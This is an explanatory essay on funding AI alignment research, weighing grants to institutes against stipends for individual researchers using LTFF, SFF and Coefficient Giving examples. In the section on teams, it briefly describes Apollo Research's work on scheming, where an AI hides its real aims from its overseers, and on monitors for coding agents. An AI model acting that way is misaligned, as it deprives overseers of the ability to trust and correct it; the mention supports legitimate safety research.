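# Funding Alignment Research: Institutes or Individual Researchers?

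## Who funds alignment research, and what a grant pays for

AI alignment research is the study of how to build AI systems that do what people intend and stay under human control. AI companies do much of it in their own safety teams. Outside the companies, it depends on grants from philanthropists, governments and the companies themselves. These funders can pay for staff at an institute, which here means any organisation that employs several researchers under common management, whether a nonprofit, a university group or a government body. They can also fund independent researchers, who have no employer directing their work, or newcomers with little or no record in the field, so that they can find out whether they can do the work.

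Recent grants show roughly what the donor could fund with $500,000. In 2025 the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which organises the investor Jaan Tallinn's giving, recommended $548,000 for METR, a nonprofit that tests what advanced AI models can do, according to the fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*. The donor could make one grant of about that size. The same round included $258,000 for research led by John Wentworth and $230,000 for research led by David Lorell, so the donor could instead fund both and have $12,000 left. Supporting newcomers costs far less. In 2023 the Long-Term Future Fund's *What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?* gave $7,500 as a representative cost of four months' support for a physics PhD student moving into AI safety, and $500,000 would pay for 66 such grants. Much of the disagreement between donors is about how to compare uses of money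 as different as a four-month trial and a contribution to METR's budget.

### What the research produces

Alignment researchers want AI systems to do what their users intend, without harmful side effects or loss of human control. They worry that methods that work on today's models may fail on more capable ones, as the UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* explains. They mostly produce papers, but they also write software tools, design tests of models, and develop arguments about what could go wrong and why.

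The institute, a British government body, chose to fund a variety of projects. LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them, both in ordinary language, so that people can follow the reasoning. The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris are applying the theory of incentives and information to the control of AI systems. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are testing a training method whose results should be easier to predict. Grants differ because a theorist may need little beyond time, while someone who trains models needs a lot of computing.

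### The kinds of grant

Core support is money that an institute's managers can spend as they choose. EA Funds' *April 2019* (2019) lists three such grants from the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF): $150,000 to the Center for Applied Rationality, and $50,000 each to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and Ought, two alignment nonprofits. A project grant pays for a specific piece of work. In practice the two overlap, because money for one cost frees an institute's other money for something else. In 2020 the LTFF gave $75,000 to the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a university group, to hire a research engineer. Oliver Habryka, the fund manager who explained the grant in EA Funds' *September 2020* (2020), evaluated it mainly as unrestricted funding for the group.

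A stipend covers one person's living costs for a set time, usually 3 to 12 months. The LTFF's 2023 price list included $120,000 for a year of work by a researcher with a machine learning PhD, and $55,000 for a theoretical computer scientist living somewhere cheap. An upskilling grant is a stipend for learning the field, and any resulting research is a bonus. Orpheus Lummis received $10,000 in 2019 to work through textbooks, rebuild well-known algorithms from scratch and read the alignment literature before starting a PhD. It was the smallest grant of its round and the one Habryka felt least sure of. Habryka accepted less checking partly because the sum was small.

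Donors who fund fellowships usually pay a programme, which then picks the fellows. These programmes run for some weeks or months and give newcomers a mentor, colleagues and a stipend. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $289,000 for one such programme, MATS, in 2025. Computing credits are the narrowest kind of help. Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, offers people doing safety research on models with downloadable weights up to $50,000 in credits for Tinker, its service for training models further (*Announcing Safety Research Grants*, 2026). Credits do not cover living costs, so they mostly help people who already have a salary or a stipend.

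### Who gives the money

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is by far the largest funder. Most of its money comes from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. It committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. It expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, and in August alone it committed $352 million, about as much as in all of 2025. Its largest commitments are to institutes, with $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation under the alignment researcher Geoffrey Irving, and more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a technical research nonprofit. The donor's $500,000 would cover about five days of the Redwood grant.

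The Survival and Flourishing Fund is much smaller. It recommended $34.33 million in 2025, up from $2.01 million in the late-2019 round listed in its *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*. The 2025 list includes biosecurity, journalism and policy groups as well as alignment research, and the $20 million to $40 million planned for 2026 also has to cover climate change and animal welfare. An independent researcher can apply only through a fiscal sponsor, a charity that receives the money on their behalf. Some of the funding, including $428,000 of METR's $548,000, is in matching pledges, which Tallinn pays only if other donors give too.

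The main government-led scheme is the Alignment Project, which the UK AI Security Institute runs with a coalition of governments, charities and companies. In its first round, it shortlisted 101 of more than 800 applications and gave over £27 million to more than 60 projects, in grants of £50,000 to £1 million. OpenAI contributed $7.5 million (£5.6 million), about a fifth of the total. It justifies the gift in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* by arguing that companies are best placed for work that needs frontier models and heavy computing, while outsiders can explore ideas that fit no company's plans. Amazon's cloud division and Anthropic contribute computing, as Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* noted at the launch. The institute promised another round for the summer of 2026, but applications are now closed, and in *The Alignment Project* it describes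 a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely.

The newest source of small grants is the Transformative AI Fund, which EA Funds opened when the LTFF closed. It has about $1 million to start with. According to EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund*, its grants usually range from $10,000 to $150,000 and rarely exceed $300,000. Individuals can apply, although the fund's managers think the field most lacks organisations.

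Several other funders matter too. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest from mid-2026, gives these figures for AI safety as a whole, which is a wider field than alignment:

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | none | $250 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million |
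| Manifund | $6 million | $6 million |
| BlueDot Impact | none | $4 million |

Many of these are guesses. The 2026 figure for Longview, for instance, simply doubles its first half-year. Some money also appears twice, because funders give to one another. The differences in scale are still plain enough, and so are the differences in style. Manifund spread its $6 million over 234 grants in 2025, an average of about $26,000. The bulletin counts 226 public grants by Coefficient Giving that year, worth around $400 million, or nearly $1.8 million each. (That total is higher than Coefficient Giving's own because it covers a somewhat different set of grants.)

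Far more money may come from people who own shares in AI companies. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, says when it arrives depends on two stock-market listings.

### The Long-Term Future Fund

The LTFF began in 2017 as a project of the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that promotes the use of evidence and reasoning to do the most good. It later became the main fund for individuals, but in mid-2018 its single manager, Nick Beckstead, gave $917,002 to four established organisations. EA Funds' *July 2018* (2018) shows that more than half went to MIRI. Beckstead suggested that the organisations spend the money on saving staff time, such as through childcare or better electronics, because a lack of money was no longer holding back their work as it once had. If he was right, giving them more money would have added little research.

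EA Funds' *November 2018* (2018) records a short round of $95,500 for a mix of newer and more established projects. The grants changed sharply the next spring, when 18 of 21, worth about $625,000 out of $875,150, went to named people. Some of them were running group projects, but many were doing research or learning how to. In 2020 the fund's managers said they would keep to small projects and individuals, arguing that private donors cannot easily make such grants themselves and that large funders made few of them. Some of the fund's donors disliked the policy and said in a survey that they would prefer grants to established, reputable institutions.

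The fund still grew. It spent $1.4 million in 2020, according to EA Funds' *May 2021* (2021), and about $9.1 million in the year to March 2023, when it accepted 263 of 878 applications. EA Funds reports that by the time the fund closed in August 2026, it had made more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million. The average grant was roughly $42,000. Coefficient Giving's one grant to Resolution is more than four times what the fund gave in total.

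The managers of the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) closed it because they wanted to stop running it. *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* gives several reasons, though the manager who wrote it says colleagues might not share them all. Making large numbers of small grants requires full-time staff, but full-time grantmakers spend little time on research or building organisations, so they lose the close knowledge they need to choose well. The LTFF had relied on people who did such work most of the week and made grants on the side. Those people now had other work that seemed more valuable, including Lightcone Commons, a new platform for joint grantmaking. For legal reasons, grants to individuals were also among the most time-consuming and the riskiest for the parent charity. Finally, the LTFF no longer filled a gap, because other funders had set up large programmes of their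 own.

About $3.7 million remained. The managers kept control of three quarters, for existing applicants and similar projects, and gave the rest to the Transformative AI Fund. They let the name lapse because they thought the LTFF's record reflected the judgement of particular people, which a new team could not inherit. Giving What We Can, which assesses funds on behalf of donors, took the same view. In *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund*, it declines to apply its LTFF evaluation to the successor and plans a new evaluation for early 2027.

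### Judging a grant

Cost-effectiveness is the amount of good done per dollar. If $500,000 leads to four useful papers when given to an institute and five when spent on stipends, the institute's papers cost $125,000 each and the others $100,000, so stipends look better. But if each of the institute's papers is worth twice as much to the field, the institute does as much good for $62,500 as stipends do for $100,000. The costs are easy to calculate, but the result also depends on how much each paper is worth, which is a judgement.

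A donor also needs to know what the next dollar would fund, known as the marginal grant. Suppose a fund has ten applications for $50,000 each, with values of 10, 9, 8 and so on down to 1. With $250,000 it funds the best five, whose average value is 8. Another $50,000 funds the sixth, which has a value of 5. Someone who gives because of the fund's average, or its famous successes, will overestimate the value of their own donation.

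The LTFF's managers tried to show donors this margin in 2023. They scored applications from −5 to +5 and funded those above a threshold, which had risen from between 2.0 and 2.5 to 2.9 as donations fell behind applications. They then published invented but typical grants that the fund might make at different levels of income over six months. The first $100,000 would cover the $55,000 stipend for the theoretical computer scientist, who came highly recommended. If the fund raised $10 million, its lowest-rated grants would include $2,000 in travel money for a student presenting a paper that the managers did not think especially important. Institutes also have a margin, where the next dollar might help hire a strong researcher or buy the electronics that Beckstead had in mind.

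The counterfactual is what would have happened without the grant. Suppose a researcher on a $60,000 stipend writes three papers in a year, but would otherwise have taken a job at an institute and written two there. The grant added one paper for $60,000, although a simple count would give three at $20,000 each. The counterfactual also depends on what other donors would have funded. In 2019 the LTFF's managers recommended two further grants, of $20,000 and $28,000, which the parent charity had declined or not yet approved when private donors paid for them. If the charity had paid promptly, the fund's report would have listed two more grants, but the same two projects would have gone ahead.

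All this is harder for research than for a health programme. A charity that hands out malaria nets can count them and use randomised trials to estimate how many deaths they prevent. Alignment funders can't make a comparable estimate, because the harm they hope to prevent lies mostly in the future, a paper may matter only years later or only if an AI company adopts its method, and researchers disagree about which lines of work are worth anything. In 2019 the LTFF gave the PhD student Alex Turner $30,000 to work on limiting an AI system's side effects. Habryka, who recommended the grant, thought this line of research very unlikely to make much progress on the core problems, but he backed it because of how Turner went about the work and because other trusted researchers were excited by it.

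Measuring is even harder when successes are rare. The managers of the Transformative AI Fund expect most of their grants to return little or nothing and an occasional great success to make up for the rest, an approach called hits-based giving. If one grant in fifty is a great success, a donor who makes ten grants will see none about 82 percent of the time. Even the donor who spends $500,000 on 66 newcomers would see none about 26 percent of the time, and could not tell from that alone whether they had chosen badly or been unlucky.

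## The case for funding institutes

Donors who prefer institutes believe that most people do better alignment research in a job than on a stipend. A stipend pays for a researcher's time. An institute also provides supervisors, colleagues with other skills, computing, access to models, and payroll administration. Because it costs more per person, its defenders have to show that this support increases research output per dollar.

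### Supervision

The argument for supervision starts from how projects tend to go without it. *Some advice on independent research* (Hobbhahn, 2022), written when Marius Hobbhahn was a PhD student doing safety research on the side, describes how an independent project usually unfolds. A funder approves a plausible proposal, and the researcher makes some progress, then hits obstacles that turn out to be larger than they looked. The researcher shrinks the project, finds the smaller version still too ambitious, and settles on one minor question. By then the grant is nearly over. The researcher publishes something unfinished, gets some kind comments and moves on, dissatisfied.

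A supervisor can shorten the time a researcher spends on a failing project. Someone who has spent two months on an idea is badly placed to judge whether to abandon it, while a supervisor has probably watched similar ideas fail and has less invested in this one. Hobbhahn's test is to ask how likely further work is to change the final verdict on a project. Anyone can apply that test alone, but he thinks people usually give up too late, and in an ordinary job a supervisor would push them to stop. If regular feedback ends a failing project after one month instead of four, the researcher gains three months for other work.

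There is little evidence on how large the gain is. The *MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective* covers 36 fellows who continued their projects after the main course of MATS, the fellowship programme. Of these, 75% published a paper, a forum post or code, and conferences accepted 57% of that work. Supervised newcomers can evidently finish projects, but these fellows had already passed a competitive selection, and many might have published without a manager.

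The same problem affects any comparison between institutes and independents. Hobbhahn describes a "perceived paradox" in which people who are good enough to do independent research well can often get hired, and people who can't get hired will probably do it badly. If he is right, institutes would produce better papers than independents even if supervision did nothing, because they hire the better researchers.

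Supervision also doesn't require a job. MATS fellows get a mentor and a research manager, and Hobbhahn advises independents to arrange something similar by writing a plan of two or three pages, showing it to someone senior early on, looking for collaborators, and committing to publish a result even if nothing worked. He worries that many people never do this, because they don't know they can or because they find approaching strangers frightening. An institute's staff get feedback without having to ask for it.

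He still thought independent research made sense for people who had a side project or were between jobs, had ideas no institute was pursuing, didn't want full-time work, couldn't find a post, or wanted to live in a particular place. The researcher Steven Byrnes replied that he had gone independent because he didn't want to move and few organisations hired remotely. Having an idea no institute is pursuing is the only reason on the list to expect better research from independence, since the other reasons concern what suits the person or which jobs exist.

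### Teams and continuity

The person with the best idea for an experiment may program slowly and write poorly. In an institute, someone else can do the programming and the writing. The LTFF's grant to the Center for Human-Compatible AI for a research engineer paid for this kind of help.

Apollo Research, which Hobbhahn later founded, divides the work further. According to its *Apollo Update May 2026*, one team studies scheming, in which an AI system hides its real aims from the people overseeing it. A second builds monitors that watch AI coding agents for dangerous behaviour, and a third works on policy. Within the monitoring team, researchers design a monitor, and product staff turn it into something companies can use and pass what they learn from real use back to the researchers. A researcher working alone could design a monitor but would struggle to run the whole cycle.

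Teams also have drawbacks. A forum commenter on Hobbhahn's later essay, *There should be more AI safety orgs*, had assumed that expanding existing organisations would be better than starting new ones, but changed their mind after talking to people at several existing organisations. Larger groups are harder to manage and slower to change direction, and one team's mistakes damage the reputation of the others. Apollo, however, has changed direction. By May 2026 it had made testing current models its second priority, behind research on how scheming might arise in future ones.

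An institute can also replace people who leave. If an engineer quits, it can hire another, and colleagues can explain the code to the replacement. When an independent researcher quits, the project usually ends. This advantage matters most for long-running work, such as tests that someone must rerun on every new model. It matters less when a project depends on one person's unusual ideas, because a new hire may not be able to continue them.

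Someone also has to handle contracts, taxes, visas and insurance. Researchers who do this themselves have less time for research. If the funder does it, the funder takes on the burden and the legal risk, which helped persuade the LTFF's managers to close the fund. Before founding Apollo, Hobbhahn feared that a shortage of operations staff would hold it back, but he found plenty of good candidates. New groups can also pay a fiscal sponsor to do much of the work.

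One objection to funding institutes is that overhead cancels out the gain, since managers and offices cost money whether or not the research goes well. Defenders of institutes can reply that independent researchers also have overhead, although it doesn't appear in any budget. Someone who spends one day a week on paperwork, grant applications and broken software is using a fifth of the stipend on overhead. Counting this time narrows the gap in cost, but closes it only if the hidden costs are as large as the visible ones, which they probably aren't for a theorist with a laptop.

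### Computing and access to models

Training a leading model in 2025 took more than 100,000 specialised chips and hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*. No ordinary nonprofit can afford that, so institutes can't match what AI companies offer their own safety teams. But institutes can offer researchers a shared computing budget, engineers who know how to use it, and working relationships with the companies, which individuals usually lack.

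An institute's relationships with AI companies may matter more than its computing power. Apollo Research tests leading models in partnership with their developers. In September 2026 it argued that outsiders who see only the finished model will miss problems that arise earlier in development, so testers need to work inside the companies with the same access as employees. Apollo would benefit from such a rule, because testing is a large part of its work. Still, a company might plausibly give that access to an institute with lawyers, security procedures and a reputation to protect, while it is hard to imagine one giving it to someone on a six-month stipend.

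Researchers can get computing power without an employer. Thinking Machines Lab gives out credits, and *Apply to MATS Summer 2026* lists a $12,000 computing budget for each fellow. A company job doesn't guarantee access either, since some employees told Transformer they had little more computing power than academics. Much alignment research needs neither chips nor private models, which is partly why OpenAI helps fund outside researchers.

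### Hobbhahn's case for more organisations

Hobbhahn had advised independent researchers, but in *There should be more AI safety orgs* (Hobbhahn, 2023) he argued that the field should give more of them jobs. He had just started Apollo and calls the piece "certainly biased" for that reason. His argument is mostly about the people existing organisations turn away.

He guessed that the field had between 2 and 20 times as many capable people as places for them. The low figure covers people who could contribute within a month of being hired, and the high figure covers those who would need up to half a year and decent mentoring. He based the guess on his impressions from Apollo's first hiring round and from seeing whom other organisations rejected, not on a formal method.

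He argued that stipends would not draw these people in. Almost nobody with a family or an established career will take the risk, and engineers who would leave a technology company for a job won't leave for a grant. He had also noticed that women seemed more reluctant than men, but called this anecdotal. Most industries expect new staff to contribute little for the first couple of months and treat this time as an investment. AI safety organisations could hire people who were useful from the first day, which was comfortable for them but left everyone else with nowhere to learn. He therefore called independent research a "band-aid". He wanted funders to offer groups of up to five people $100,000 to $300,000 each for a year's trial, including computing and office costs. If a group failed, little would be lost, because many of its members would otherwise have done no safety work.

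One reply to the essay came from a machine learning engineer who had led a team in industry and spent about $10,000 a week training models. The engineer had worked alone on alignment for a year and a half, helped by a small LTFF grant, while one organisation after another turned them down. They were tired of having no colleagues and were considering a part-time industry job to be on a team again. They found a good position through the comment. The case supports Hobbhahn's point about the value of colleagues, though this engineer, unlike the ones he had in mind, took the grant.

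Funders were less keen. Ajeya Cotra, then the only person at Open Philanthropy working mainly on technical safety grants, said that new organisations often brought complications, especially when the founders were young. Open Philanthropy set a higher bar for funding someone to start an organisation than for funding the same person's PhD or career change. Linch, a manager of the LTFF, expected the fund to choose more independent researchers and its existing grantees over most new organisations, even with twice the money. Ben West, another commenter, thought most potential founders would do more good as managers in existing institutes. Hobbhahn answered that those institutes were hiring too slowly to give these people teams, and might not want their ideas. West pointed out that organisations tend to grow in proportion to their size, so large ones usually add more people.

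For a donor, Hobbhahn's essay is a better argument for funding a new group than for funding an established institute. If existing institutes can't expand, another $500,000 for one of them won't create the jobs he wants. His argument supports funding an established institute only if the money pays for a post that would not otherwise exist.

Some of Hobbhahn's premises have held up better than others. Competition for places has become much fiercer. MATS accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3% in summer 2025, according to figures its co-director Ryan Kidd gave in the discussion of his *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025). About 2,200 people applied for the summer 2026 programme, and MATS made roughly 120 offers. These figures don't show how many of the rejected applicants could do good research, which Hobbhahn was trying to estimate.

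People who do get into MATS now seem to find work. Hobbhahn wanted at least half of its fellows to get jobs straight after the programme. MATS now puts the share of alumni working in AI safety or security at about 80%, though that includes people who took a while to find a job. Among the 2024 extension fellows, a third were doing independent research about five months later, so it was still serving as a stopgap.

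He wanted the field to grow tenfold every two years, but it has grown far more slowly. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that there were about 300 full-time technical researchers in 2022 and 600 in 2025. At his pace, there would have been about 9,500 by 2025. Money has become much less scarce since he wrote, at least for large organisations, so a lack of it can no longer explain most of the shortfall.

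His claim that experienced engineers will take a job but not a stipend is untested, and he gave no figures for it. Surveys of MATS alumni can't test it, because they cover only people who were willing to join a programme that pays a stipend.

### Drift

An institute's staff may also drift toward work that mainly makes AI more capable, or toward whatever brings prestige. Richard Ngo, who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, describes the drift toward capabilities in *What just happened?* (2026). At OpenAI, researchers who cared about alignment worked on WebGPT, a model that could browse the internet, partly because looking things up might make models more honest. WebGPT led to ChatGPT, and Ngo ranks ChatGPT's launch among the events that did most to speed up AI. DeepMind researchers presented their chatbot Sparrow as alignment work, and it became important for the later Gemini models. Ngo blames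 rationalisation more than lying, because almost any project helps safety in some possible future, and people who want influence or money tend to find that future convincing.

Ngo's examples are all companies with products to sell, so a donor to a nonprofit would not be funding those teams. But nonprofits face other pressures. They have no market to test whether their research is useful, so, as one commenter on Kidd's essay argued, they take their cues from funders, AI companies and the Bay Area's sense of who is important. Another commenter said that people easily switch from the real problem to an easier, useless one. Universities are susceptible to fashion too. Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe, quoted in Transformer, joked that academics took up mechanistic interpretability, the study of a model's inner workings, partly because funders need people to give grants to.

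Hobbhahn replied in 2023 that an organisation with less than about $50 million couldn't train models close to the frontier anyway, and that funders could choose leaders with a record of caring about safety. The point about money is true but misses much of the danger, since an idea that makes models more capable can cost almost nothing. At a retreat in early 2023, members of ACS, a small research group, discussed giving language models space to write out their reasoning and building software around them so that they could act. They saw that this would make models more capable, so they published nothing and went on with other research. One of them recalled this in a reply to Ngo's essay, and added that the group then had trouble keeping people and raising money. ACS shows that an institute can resist drift, but that it may lose staff and donations it needs by doing so. Core support from a donor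 who values restraint would make resisting easier.

Apollo is now a test of whether formal safeguards can protect an institute's purpose. In January 2026 Apollo Research (2026) announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social purpose, because it expected demand for its work to outgrow what a nonprofit could supply. It raised money from investors and set up a product team. As safeguards, it keeps research separate from the product team, still takes some philanthropic money, and reserves board seats for "mission directors" who are independent of the company and its funders. They hold one of the three seats now and will hold two of six if the board grows, so the other directors can outnumber them. Apollo had said since 2023 that it might make such a change, and the company paid the nonprofit for its intellectual property at a value set by an outside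 firm. Still, people who gave to a nonprofit in 2023 helped build what is now a company with shareholders. Whether Apollo has drifted from its purpose depends on what it does when a profitable product and an important research question need the same engineers.

Individual researchers can also drift from alignment work, for example when a stipend runs out and an AI company offers a salary. Hobbhahn warned that a shortage of safety jobs might lead more people to join the teams that make models more capable. Someone who helped the Machine Intelligence Research Institute with recruitment workshops from 2018 to 2020 recalled that the participant whose mind they had most obviously changed ended up working on capabilities at OpenAI. An institute can at least offer such people a salary and colleagues who will notice when their work changes.

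### Hiring below the average

A growing institute may have to hire people who are weaker than its existing staff. The clearest dispute about this concerns MATS, a programme from which institutes recruit. Kidd says that MATS fellows have become steadily stronger, citing their mentors' ratings, the jobs they get afterwards and a coding test. One critic replied that the typical fellow had obviously become worse, and that half the fellows in a recent programme couldn't really explain by the end why AI might threaten human survival. A fellow who attended both the fourth and eighth rounds thought quality had slipped a little, although the fourth had more very weak people. The dispute is partly about what quality means. Fellows may now be better at machine learning but worse at judging which problems matter, which would make both sides right.

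Kidd also argues that growth is worth it even if the average researcher gets worse, because the total effect will be larger. But if a new hire costs as much as an existing researcher and does half as much good, the institute's total output rises while the donor gets half the output per dollar that the institute's record would suggest. The return is lower still if the new hire takes up a senior researcher's time.

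### When institutes win on output per dollar

Suppose, for illustration, that a year on a stipend costs $80,000 and a year at an institute costs $200,000 with everything included. The donor's $500,000 then buys six and a quarter years of independent work or two and a half years at the institute. If an independent loses half of each year to dead ends and paperwork, and someone at the institute loses only two months, the donor gets 37.5 productive months from independents and 25 from the institute. The time saved at the institute doesn't make up for its higher cost. To match the independents, each productive month there must also be worth at least one and a half times as much, because of better engineering, better access to models or better choice of problems. If drift wastes a fifth of the institute's productive months, each of the others must be worth nearly twice as much.

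That calculation assumes that the same person would take either offer. If Hobbhahn is right about experienced engineers, many wouldn't, and the donor is comparing an engineer who would otherwise have stayed at a technology company with whoever would accept a stipend. Funding the institute can then be the better choice even if it costs much more, provided that the engineer is good enough and would otherwise do little useful safety work. The donation must also create a post that no larger funder would have paid for.

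Institutes are most likely to be the better choice for experiments that need several kinds of skill or private access to models, when the next hire is an experienced person who would not work alone and whose job nobody else would fund. They are least likely to be the better choice for theory, when the researcher already has a good idea and would pursue it just as well independently.

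## The case for funding individual researchers

Donors who prefer to fund individuals think a good researcher usually knows better than a donor or manager what to work on. They find someone capable, cover that person's costs and let them choose the problem. The economist Tyler Cowen makes grants this way through Emergent Ventures, a programme for people with ambitious ideas in many fields, and expects grantees to have a better sense of what matters than he does. The approach is appealing in alignment because experts disagree about which problems are worth solving.

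### Judging and paying people

Supporters of this approach say that people are easier to judge than organisations. Many people contribute to an organisation's results, and a nonprofit has no profits to show whether its work is useful. A donor can read an individual researcher's record. One supporter thinks an hour is enough to get a good idea of how promising someone is.

A critic thought the opposite was true for most small donors, those who give less than about $200,000 a year and spend under five hours a week on it. The critic argued that these donors can easily find several organisations and pick one that will probably do some good, but that picking exceptional people is difficult and error-prone. The supporter conceded that most philanthropists probably shouldn't fund people directly, but maintained that more of them should. A donor with $500,000 has more money than the critic's small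 donor but may still spend under five hours a week on giving.

Professional funders judge a young organisation largely by its people, though an older one also has results they can assess. In 2021 Asya Bergal, who chaired the LTFF, assessed a new team at Rethink Priorities, a research organisation. EA Funds reported that because the team had little record, Bergal judged the staff she knew of as if they had applied individually, and decided she was willing to pay for a year of their time to see what they produced.

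Donors who already know a researcher are probably best placed to judge their promise. One donor described giving one-off gifts of a few thousand dollars to friends who were short of money and doing important work. Most of them later won large grants or contracts from respected organisations, but the donor had seen their promise years earlier, before they had turned their early ideas into something a stranger could assess. Some of them might have succeeded without the gift, though, and a donor who doesn't have such friends can't copy the method.

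Supporters also say that less of the money goes on operations, since an individual needs no office, legal entity or accounts department. This is true for some people. John Wentworth, probably the best-known independent alignment researcher, wrote in *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency* that each of his grant applications took about a day and that decisions usually came within a month. That is much less than a day a week of hidden overhead. The funder still has work to do, though, as the LTFF's managers found.

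The last part of the argument is that a few top performers do most of the good, so a donor should pay them and skip everyone else. Adam Gleave, another LTFF manager, held a mild version of this view. He would rather have ten researchers who each produce 1.1 units of research than eleven who each produce one. The total is the same, but people in a smaller field spend less time keeping each other informed, and a higher average standard attracts better recruits. However, many top performers already have salaries. Paying one of them to leave an institute adds research only if they do better work outside it, without the colleagues who may have helped them excel.

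### Autonomy

A researcher with no employer can drop a project as soon as it looks hopeless, without persuading a manager or finding other work for a team. They can also start one that no institute wants. In his guide, Wentworth argues that this freedom is especially valuable in alignment because the field has no paradigm, meaning no agreed set of problems and methods. Researchers are trying to prevent failures in technology that doesn't fully exist yet, and he thinks they lack the right way to describe the problem. Wentworth thinks the field needs more attempts at a description, and someone working alone has to make their own instead of adopting an institute's, as new employees usually do.

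Wentworth admits that this has a drawback. The historian Thomas Kuhn observed that before Newton, everyone who wrote about optics had to rebuild the subject from its foundations and spent much of each book arguing with rival schools. Independent alignment researchers likewise have to spend a lot of time explaining why their problem matters and why their tools might work. Many are also less original than they hoped. Wentworth quotes Adam Shimi, another independent researcher, who noticed that most people trying to do something new take the most obvious approach, which everyone else has already tried. Wentworth recommends using knowledge that other alignment researchers lack, and he draws on systems biology, economics and statistical mechanics. This advice suits someone with an unusual education much better than a typical programmer who has taken a course in machine learning.

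Supporters also cite evidence from other sciences that funding researchers rather than specified projects leads to more novel ideas and more influential papers. This supports giving researchers freedom, but not having them work alone, since a university scientist with an unrestricted grant has that freedom and still has colleagues.

Funders can give this freedom deliberately. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher who helped the LTFF choose grants in 2021, wanted people with a strong record to have "a sort of tenure", so that they could work on whatever excited them even when the fund's managers didn't find it convincing. He applied this idea indirectly to David Reber, who received $3,273 to build a demonstration of a theoretical AI system designed by the researcher Michael Cohen. Hubinger doubted that the system's safety guarantees would hold in modern AI, but he backed the grant partly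 because Cohen had done useful work and was keen to work with Reber.

Other managers of the same fund had doubts about long periods of independent research. Gleave set a fairly high bar for it because he thought it was hard to be productive in isolation. He supported a year's grant for Shimi because Shimi had a PhD, talked to Hubinger for about an hour a week, and was looking for a job that the pandemic had made hard to find. Daniel Eth recommended a third grant to Tegan McCaslin, who compared biological evolution with machine learning, but he worried that independent research in general can lose touch with what the field needs, get too little feedback, and go unread even when it is good, because no organisation circulates it. Eth thought McCaslin had avoided the first problem but not the last. He considered her research important and neglected, and thought many people who would have found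 it useful didn't know it existed.

### Whether researchers do worse alone

Many people in the field believe that most researchers do worse work alone than in a university, a nonprofit or a company. When a reader raised this with supporters of funding individuals, one respondent disagreed, arguing that jobs at AI companies had led many alignment researchers to do what was basically capabilities work, and that academics often ended up doing the same or chasing prestige. The respondent said most of the best research had come from independents and very small organisations, including Redwood Research and the Alignment Research Center when each had three or four people.

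The same reply acknowledged that many independents never find traction, and that larger organisations get more reliable output from the people they hire. But it said a large fraction of that output is harmful on balance, because people who get stuck on hard questions drift into machine learning engineering. The two sides therefore agree on much of what each approach produces, but disagree about its value. Suppose ten people work alone and seven produce nothing, while ten people at an institute each produce a competent paper. Someone who values the papers will favour the institute, but someone who thinks half of them speed up dangerous AI will not. The reply gave no count of good and bad papers, so it can't settle this disagreement. It is also better evidence for small teams than for people working alone, and Redwood has since grown too large to count as an example.

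Another reader asked whether funding a person differed from funding a small team, since an individual can have collaborators. The answer was that the recipient controls the money and can change projects or partners, even while attached to a university. By that definition, some grants to groups are grants to people. In 2021 the LTFF promised up to $200,000 to David Krueger for a new alignment lab at Cambridge, and Krueger could choose the students and computers. Gleave saw a risk that the money would support a student the fund would have turned down, but thought Krueger had good reason to recruit well and would benefit from being able to make quick offers. A donor who mainly wants to give a researcher freedom can do so inside an institute, but will also pay for some of its overhead.

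No one has shown that funding individuals solves the problem that nonprofits get no clear signal when they fail. A person working alone on alignment theory has no customers either, and has fewer colleagues to point out mistakes.

### Independence from AI companies

Researchers can be independent of AI companies as well as of an employer. *The case for independent AI safety funding* argues that companies have a financial interest in playing down serious risks or preferring remedies that help their business. Researchers outside the companies may feel freer to say that a company is acting irresponsibly. They can also work on what companies neglect, such as alignment theory or the inner workings of small models. Companies have later adopted some methods that outsiders developed.

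This argument supports nonprofits and universities as much as individuals, but individuals have the extra advantage of having no partnership to protect. An institute that tests unreleased models needs the developers' permission, so its managers may hesitate to publish criticism of them, whereas someone proving theorems at home doesn't need that access.

People who don't draw a company salary haven't always criticised openly. Ngo argues in *What just happened?* that the alignment community as a whole was extremely afraid of criticising powerful people in public, and so failed to establish who was rationalising or lying. Many people in that community didn't work for an AI company, though some of them may have hoped to later, or had friends who did.

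Independent researchers also depend on their funders, and the funders depend on one another. *July 2021* (Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, 2021) lists LTFF grants of $982,469 and mentions that the fund had received $675,000 from Jaan Tallinn through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. A researcher who applied to both funds that year was partly applying for the same donor's money. The two funds also coordinated directly. If the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave money to Krueger, the first $120,000 would go back to the LTFF. Newer funders aren't always more independent of AI companies. OpenAI helps fund the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, and many of the expected new donors own shares in AI companies.

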